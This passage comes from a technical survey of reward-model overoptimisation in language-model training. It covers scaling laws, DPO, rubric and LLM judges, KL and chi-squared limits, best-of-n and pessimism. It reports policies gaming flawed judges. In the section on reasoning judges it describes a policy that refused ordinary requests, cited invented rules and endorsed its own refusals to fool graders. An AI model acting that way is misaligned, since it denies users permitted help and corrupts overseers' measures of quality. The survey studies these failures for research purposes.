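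Most of the gain comes well before the peak. On the same curve, best-of-4 gains 0.34 and best-of-16 gains 0.49, nearly four fifths of the maximum. The gain falls slowly past the peak and is still 0.58 at best-of-60,000. It reaches zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 with a gain of 0.90, and the score falls back to the base model's level at about 148. Because the peak depends exponentially on a/b, small changes in b can move it a lot. Reducing b by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to a KL divergence of 35 and raises the gain there to 1.07. A stopping point tuned for one reward model can therefore be badly wrong for a slightly different one.

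Finding the peak requires gold scores, which developers of real systems don't have. The learned reward keeps rising past the peak, roughly in proportion to d.

A KL limit also does not carry over from one optimiser to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score and to overshoot it, perhaps because some of its changes to the policy affect neither the gold score nor the learned reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead of KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

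### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. For reinforcement learning, *a* was almost the same at every proxy size, while *b* fell roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. A larger proxy therefore mainly delays and softens the decline in true quality.

Policy size made less difference. With the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

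More comparisons helped only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues later proposed one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theorem treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and limits the possible gain to

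σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore gives no further gain. When data is the limit, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

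In the experiments, the highest gold score over all values of n up to 8,192 followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. They clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). The pattern also held when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The theorem puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict a fall. The experiments selected or reweighted stored responses rather than training a policy, so they don't show whether the same law holds for PPO.

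In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did less than its role in the theory would suggest. It raised the learned reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Training settled at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as if it had been stopped early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other runs.

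### Training directly on preferences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three loss functions (DPO's own, a squared loss called IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC). They then used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries of 256 new posts beat those in the dataset.

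As β fell and the policies moved further from the base model, win rates rose and then dropped. Many runs reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A single win rate measured on 256 posts can have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the evidence is the pattern across many runs rather than any one result.

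The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not determine its exact equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which many different policies can minimise. Suppose the data contain two responses, each preferred once over the other, and the base model gives them equal probability. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving each almost nothing and putting the rest on a third response that no labeller saw. In a small simulated decision tree, all three methods shifted substantial probability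 to sequences outside the data.

Longer answers explained only part of the decline, since correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove it. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the preference data had no visible relationship with win rate, so the training statistics could not be used to identify the better policies.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Some ask it for an overall score. Others give it a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer to the particular prompt, and reward the policy for each criterion met. The usual optimiser is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

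Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected.

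| Judge used in training | Medical: newly credited criteria rejected by the panel | Science: newly credited criteria rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the learned reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, this policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell, losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. A common mistake by the weak judge was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one.

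*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original design. The 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b supplied the gold scores, from 0 to 9. The researchers fitted judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to about 164,000 of its ratings, then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies reached a learned reward close to the maximum of 9 while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

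The flaws a policy exploits depend on the policy as well as the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. The study therefore measures how often each happens before training and uses these rates to predict which flaws will spread. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight, because it divides the difference between each response's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, its weight is about 2.6. On hard prompts, that one success is often a response that exploited a flaw in the judge, so training strongly reinforces the exploit.

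Making the judge more accurate on ordinary outputs may not stop the policy from exploiting it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used true labels to correct judges in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The policy still exploited the judge when the labelled outputs came from the base model.

### When the gold model is wrong

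The gold-and-proxy design is a good but narrow test of how far a proxy reward model can be optimised before its scores diverge from those of the gold model it imitates. The gold score defines true quality within the experiment, so the proxy has clearly failed when the two curves separate. Applying the result to human judgement requires the further assumption that the gold model's errors do not affect the shape of the curves.

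*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends a version of this assumption. It argues that a constant error in the gold judge's scores would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises, so the divergence must be real. This is correct for a constant bias, but real judges' biases vary with the output. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise plus a bias that depends on the response, such as a bias towards long or flattering answers. This bias grows during training as the policy adopts the favoured style. If the gold judge shares the reward model's bias, both scores rise together and the experiment does not detect the reward hacking.

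Liu and colleagues observed this in the other half of their study. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' gold scores kept climbing, slowly at first and then quickly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. By the usual measure, overoptimisation had disappeared. But when the researchers read one policy's outputs, they found it was refusing ordinary requests, citing invented rules that forbade them and adding text endorsing the refusal. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used this strategy, and the policy still fooled the gold judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions several times.

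The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated this 8-billion-parameter policy's responses above the baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put the policy just behind OpenAI's o3.

The reasoning judges had learned partly by copying the gold judge's written reasoning. Optimising against judges trained without those examples led to the familiar fall in the gold score. One plausible explanation is that copying the reasoning also copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the reasoning judge could also fool the gold judge. Overall accuracy does not explain the difference. The gold score rose with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which scored 86 for agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect. It collapsed with a 14-billion-parameter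 judge without reasoning, which scored 88.

Even a strong reference panel can give the wrong answer if it applies the wrong criteria. The three models used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Strong judges rated the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B above the base model when they had the rubric, but below it when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Whether this run counts as a success depends on which judgements represent the true reward.

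The original experiment contains a small example of the same difficulty. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it chose a worse answer, about a pothole damaging passing vehicles, but the gold score rose to 0.55.

Errors in the gold model can also exaggerate the damage. The gold model was also trained on people's ratings of ordinary outputs, so it may score good responses of an unfamiliar kind too low. Gao and colleagues list similarity between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to people, and note that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

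Tasks with known answers avoid the problem, because a program can check the policy's work without relying on another model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used the GSM8K school mathematics problems and found that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that have had no special training as judges. This confirms that the failure is more than a disagreement between two models. For open-ended writing and advice, the equivalent check would be to have people rate outputs all along the curve, which none of these experiments did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also relied on a gold model, with 7 billion parameters. It found that repeatedly retraining the proxy on fresh outputs reduced overoptimisation but did not end it.

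## Limiting how far the trained model can move from the base model

Because the learned reward gives no sign of when to stop, many developers decide in advance how far the policy may move from the base model. There are three main ways to measure that distance, all based on the likelihood ratio w(y) = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x):

- the largest value of w over all outputs
- the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E[(w − 1)²], averaged over the base model's outputs
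- the KL divergence, the average of log w over the trained policy's outputs

If the ratio w never exceeds C, then the χ² divergence is at most C − 1 and the KL divergence is at most log C. But a small KL or χ² divergence still allows a few outputs to have very large ratios.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Suppose training is constrained so that no output becomes more than C times as likely as it was under the base model. A set of outputs with base probability p then has probability at most C·p after training, however bad the reward model is. For any non-negative measure of harm, the trained model's expected harm is likewise at most C times the base model's.

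The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is the simplest method built around a cap on how many times as likely an output can become as it was under the base model. It ranks the base model's outputs by learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model, and the rest never appear. No other policy with a cap of 1/q has a higher expected learned reward.

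In the four-output example, a cap of 5 means keeping the top 20% of the base model's outputs, which are D (1%) and C (19%). The quantilizer returns D 5% of the time and C 95% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.76, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.69 for best-of-n with the best choice of n. A policy optimised for the true reward could reach at most 0.785 under the same cap.

This policy still exceeds the 2% ceiling on D from the earlier example. A cap of 2 meets the ceiling exactly and lowers the true reward to 0.60. With a cap of 100, the quantilizer can return D every time, which gives a true reward of zero.

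Best-of-n already caps the ratio at n, and a short calculation gives the other two distances. If the base model's outputs all have different scores, the percentile u of a random output's learned reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the likelihood ratio at that percentile. Averaging its logarithm over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence, and averaging (w − 1)² over the base outputs gives χ²:

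KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that these values are upper limits even when outputs have tied scores. The proof assumes that best-of-n changes only how often each score appears, so outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities. An earlier proof for KL required a finite set of outputs, each with a different score.

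For n = 64, the ratio is at most 64, KL is at most 3.17, and χ² is at most 31.3. The table shows how common a one-in-a-million output could become under each of these limits alone.

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 64 | 0.0064% |
| χ² at most 31.3 | 0.56% |
| KL at most 3.17 | 27% |

Best-of-64 satisfies all three limits, so it can produce the output at most 0.0064% of the time. Another optimiser with the same KL divergence could produce it in more than a quarter of its responses. A KL figure therefore gives little information about rare harms unless we also know how the developer optimised the policy.

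### The cost of a cap

The same arithmetic applies to good outputs. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 64 keeps the success rate below 0.01%. Solving it half the time would require a cap of at least 500,000, which would also let an equally rare harmful output appear half the time. A KL limit of about 6.2 would allow the same change. These limits treat good and harmful outputs alike, so only the reward model can distinguish between them.

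A strict cap is useful only when the base model is already capable. A model that succeeds 5% of the time could in principle reach 100% under a cap of 20.

The cap also has to apply to the whole output. If a software agent uses best-of-4 at each of ten turns, the ratio for the full sequence of actions can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million.

### Why a small KL divergence can permit a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail badly when a reward model occasionally makes huge errors. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that target on average while staying within the limit.

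The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. These outputs each score more than t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(c / (t · P(r > t)))

where P(r > t) is the base model's chance of exceeding the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t rises.

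Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model, and the extreme scores are all errors. Suppose also that the trained policy raises this probability to 10/t. When t is 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. Outputs above this threshold score 1,500 on average, so the average learned reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. When t is one million, the gain is the same but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. The policy then differs from the base model in only one response in 100,000, so the true reward hardly changes. Capping the likelihood ratio at 64 would limit the average learned reward to 6, compared with 1.5 for the base model.

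Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution, a limited KL divergence permits only a limited gain in average reward, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For example, raising the average of a normal distribution by 15 standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least 112. Mroueh shows that if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain is at most σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the matching normal distribution. For best-of-64, this bound is about 2.5σ.

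The same distinction applies to the reward model's error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this inequality, which holds for every λ above zero:

E_π|e| ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀ exp(λ|e|)]

The last term averages the exponential of the error over the base model's outputs. It is finite for small λ if the error is light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite and the inequality does not limit the error.

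Light tails do not guarantee that training will improve the policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption and is hard to weaken. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come mostly from middling outputs that the reward model overrates, so strong selection can't raise the typical quality of a selected output by more than one standard deviation.

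Heavy-tailed errors also prevent a very selective quantilizer from improving on the base model. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs above a very high score threshold are no better on average than the base model's, because the highest scores are mostly error. The quantilizer's cap still limits how common harmful outputs can become.

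#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, with no evidence of a heavy tail. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

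They then searched directly for high-scoring text. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The exploit in the theorem gains far more reward with far less KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

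These results suggest that heavy tails aren't the usual cause of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, meaning that the features that earn an undeserved high score also make the output worse.

A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice when the largest errors are big enough to behave like a heavy tail. Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the extreme case but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

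### The chi-squared bound

A limit on χ² gives protection that depends only on the variance of the error. Let e be the reward model's error and ē its average over the base model's outputs. The policy's error exceeds ē by

E_π[e] − ē = E_π₀[(w − 1)(e − ē)]

This is true because multiplying by w turns an average over the base model into an average over the policy, and w itself averages 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

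E_π[e] − ē ≤ √(χ² · Var(e))

where Var(e) is the variance of the error under the base model. The true gain equals the learned gain minus this excess error, so

true gain ≥ learned gain − √(χ² · Var(e))

In the four-output example, the error is 2 on D and zero elsewhere, which gives a variance of 0.0396. The quantilizer with a cap of 5 has a χ² of 4, so its excess error is at most 0.40. Its learned reward rises by 0.44, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.04. The actual gain is 0.36. The bound is loose here because most of the added probability goes to C, which the reward model scores correctly.

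A KL bound can be tighter than a chi-squared bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the excess error is also at most s√(2·KL). For best-of-64 that is 2.5s, while the chi-squared bound gives 5.6s. But the chi-squared bound needs only a finite variance, whereas the KL bound needs light tails, which are harder to check.

#### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

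Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a similar argument to define what makes a learned reward a reasonable proxy. They require a positive correlation r between the learned and true rewards over the base model's behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimisation leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base model. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

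true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here each σ is a standard deviation under the base model. When both rewards are standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one, the learned reward equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². The theorem holds because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much that remainder can grow. In the four-output example, r is about 0.71, and the theorem guarantees that the quantilizer raises the true reward by at least 0.054.

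The theorem does not show that a real improvement is available. If the right-hand side is negative for every policy, the developer's only safe choice is the base model. The developer also needs to estimate r, which requires some measurements of true quality on the base model's outputs.

For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence from the base policy over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, instead of comparing its choices one state at a time. In one of their tests, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every choice, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting how far each choice diverges cannot, in general, guarantee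 any improvement in true reward.

They trained policies in five settings, including RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
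| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as choices | 16.94 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous in every setting. In the glucose simulator, what the penalty measured mattered much more than whether it used KL or χ². For RLHF, where one response counts as one action, the two ways of measuring are the same, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on states alone did better than any χ² penalty. Each figure uses the best penalty strength for that method, which a developer could find only with access to the true reward.

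### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Replacing the KL penalty with (β/2)·χ² changes the shape of the optimal policy. The likelihood ratio becomes

w(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in a straight line with the learned reward, while under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, it can't exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 21, compared with hundreds of millions for a tilted policy.

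In the four-output example with β = 0.2, this policy returns D about 9% of the time and has a true reward of 0.61, compared with 93% and 0.04 for the tilted policy. β multiplies a different quantity in each case, so it is fairer to compare the two penalties at their best settings. The true reward peaks at 0.63 with the chi-squared penalty and at just under 0.45 with the KL penalty.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called χPO, which replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w. The extra term penalises very large ratios. The method also clips extreme differences between the two responses in a comparison.

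Their theorem assumes that people choose according to Bradley–Terry, that the model can represent the optimal penalised policy, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a fixed range. Under these assumptions, with β chosen well, the regret against any comparison policy π* shrinks in proportion to

√(C_avg / N)

where N is the number of human comparisons and C_avg is the average likelihood ratio of π* over its own outputs. Only the policy we want to match needs good coverage in the data. Guarantees for DPO generally depend on the coverage of every policy that training might produce, including bad ones. In one constructed example, DPO's regret falls only as 1/log N for any choice of β, while χPO's falls as 1/√N.

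The guarantee includes a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if the true rewards span a range of 5, so a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect. The best β also depends on C_avg, which is unknown in practice.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts. At β = 0.05 with one pass through the data, a common setting for DPO, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. The chi-squared term therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage from poorly tuned settings.

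### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Best-of-n needs no separate penalty, but raising n both makes the candidates more likely to include a good output and exposes the selection to rarer errors in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out when a single value of n can make a good output likely while limiting exposure to these errors.

They measure the reward model's error by its root-mean-square value ε over the base model's outputs. No method that relies on the reward model can do well in every case. For any such method, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

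¼ · √C_avg · ε

so this is the standard against which they judge best-of-n. They give two upper bounds for it, depending on how well the base model covers the comparison policy.

If we know only the average ratio C_avg, the regret is at most about

R · C_avg · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε

where R is the range of the reward. The first term is the risk of having too few samples. The second is the cost of selecting overrated outputs, and it follows from Cauchy–Schwarz with a ratio of at most n. At the best choice of n, the sum shrinks only as ε^(2/3). For an error of 0.01 that is about 0.046, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n can't do better.

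The result improves if the coverage coefficient C_max, the largest likelihood ratio, is also small. The first term then becomes R·exp(−n/C_max), which falls much faster as n grows. With C_max = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.40 at n = 10 and 0.08 at n = 46, then rises to 0.32 at n = 1,000. When n is near C_max·log(R/ε), best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible dependence on ε.

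The average and largest ratios can be very different. If the comparison policy produces one output a thousand times more often than the base model does, but only once in a thousand responses, that output adds only 1 to the average ratio but makes the largest ratio at least 1,000. The two are equal when outputs are either right or wrong and the comparison policy is the base model restricted to right answers. Every right answer then has the same ratio, 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate. Best-of-n is close to optimal for such tasks if n is well chosen.

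For other tasks, Huang and colleagues propose sampling from the chi-squared policy directly. Their algorithm draws n outputs from the base model, uses their scores to estimate λ, then considers each output in turn and accepts it with probability proportional to max(0, r − λ). The algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant if β suits the problem. Drawing more outputs only brings the algorithm closer to a fixed target policy, so its guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

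They compared best-of-n with the new algorithm on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models and generating 20,000 responses per prompt. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which is within the error bars of no change. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because best-of-n should do well on tasks with right and wrong answers.

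### Choosing n before true quality falls

A developer using best-of-n has to find the point where more samples stop helping. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate this point from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores.

Their method, HedgeTune, converts the learned scores to percentiles and estimates q(u), the average true reward of outputs at percentile u. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then the average of q(u) weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

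∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and HedgeTune solves this numerically. It can do the same for soft best-of-n, the randomised variant. There the peak comes where the true reward and the learned percentile have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random each time. If the learned rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilted policy with the same expected learned reward, so it offers a cheap way to imitate KL-penalised training.

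According to one theorem, when a model samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest learned reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it can fail unless quality first rises and then falls with an output's percentile under the learned reward, which is the usual picture of overoptimisation. Suppose only two groups of outputs are good: those between the 65th and 75th percentiles and those in the top 0.05%. The chance of returning a good output is 10% at n = 1, rises to 15% at n = 3, falls to 1% at n = 20 and reaches 63% at n = 2,000. A developer should therefore check the estimated curve over the whole range of n instead of stopping at the first peak.

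Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the learned reward correct except among its top-scoring responses, where they reversed its relationship with true quality. When the reversal affected the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. They then used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The best setting was to use the base model unchanged if the reward model was misleading from the start.

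The main difficulty is collecting true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge, but that judge's mistakes then affect the choice of n. Large values of n also need large calibration sets, because best-of-1,000 takes 63% of its answers from the top 0.1% of outputs, and a calibration set of 1,000 contains about one of those. The method also sets n from an average over prompts, although the best value may differ between prompts.

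### The case against the KL penalty

Wang and colleagues argue that limiting how far the model can move from the base model addresses the wrong problem, because the model is still trained to maximise a faulty reward. In their view, the KL penalty is a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward, and it can also rule out good policies that are far from the base model. They would rather correct the reward itself.

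Some recent training omits the KL penalty. In 2025, Hu and colleagues trained a reasoning model using PPO without a KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed the term from GRPO training on long chains of reasoning. Both groups reported good results, and Yu and colleagues argued that a model learning to reason should be free to move far from its starting point.

These examples are weak evidence about learned rewards. Hu and colleagues used rule-based rewards, in which a program checks the final answer, and the reasoning tasks in the other project also had checkable answers. A learned reward becomes less reliable when the policy writes in an unfamiliar style, which is the main reason for staying near the base model. A checking program can contain mistakes, but an unfamiliar style alone doesn't make it less reliable. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training against a learned reward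 without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with either kind of penalty raised it above the base model's level.

The first part of the criticism is stronger. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training earlier on the same curve of true quality, as we would expect if it only limits movement. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the learned reward to hedge against its errors. They report that this method reached a peak true reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 1.20 for PPO. These peaks were measured with a held-out gold model, so reaching them in practice would still require knowing when to stop training. Their method also still uses distance from the base model. Its correction grows with the policy's KL divergence, because they expect the reward model to be less reliable further away.

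## Using the reward model's uncertainty and collecting new feedback

A limit on movement from the base model treats all unfamiliar outputs alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. A developer can also target the reward model's errors directly, either by lowering the scores of outputs on which the comparisons provide little evidence (called pessimism) or by asking people to label more of those outputs.

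### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible reward

Pessimism has three steps:

1. Form the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one.
2. Score each policy by its expected reward under whichever function in the set is least favourable to it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the four-output example, suppose the comparisons determine the rewards of A, B and C to within 0.05, but the reward of D, which is rare in the data, only to within 2. The lowest plausible rewards are then 0.15, 0.45, 0.75 and 0. Tilting the base model by these lower bounds at β = 0.2 returns D 0.08% of the time and gives a true reward of 0.68, whereas tilting it by the ordinary learned reward returns D 93% of the time and gives a true reward of 0.04.

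A short argument shows why this works in general. Let J be a policy's true reward and Ĵ its worst-case score. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest worst-case score. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The second bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case score. The third is never positive if the true reward is in the set, because the worst-case score is then no higher than the true value. Regret is therefore at most the first bracket, the amount by which the worst-case score underestimates the best policy's true value. The data have to cover the best policy well, but not every bad policy that training might find.

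All of this depends on the set containing the true reward. If the developer wrongly believed that D's reward was between 1.9 and 2.1, they would still choose D when using pessimism.

### The guarantee for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the features φ could be the activations just before the reward model's final layer. Maximum likelihood estimates the weights θ̂ from n comparisons. A matrix Σ, built from the differences in features between compared outputs, records how much the comparisons varied in each direction. The pessimistic score of a policy is

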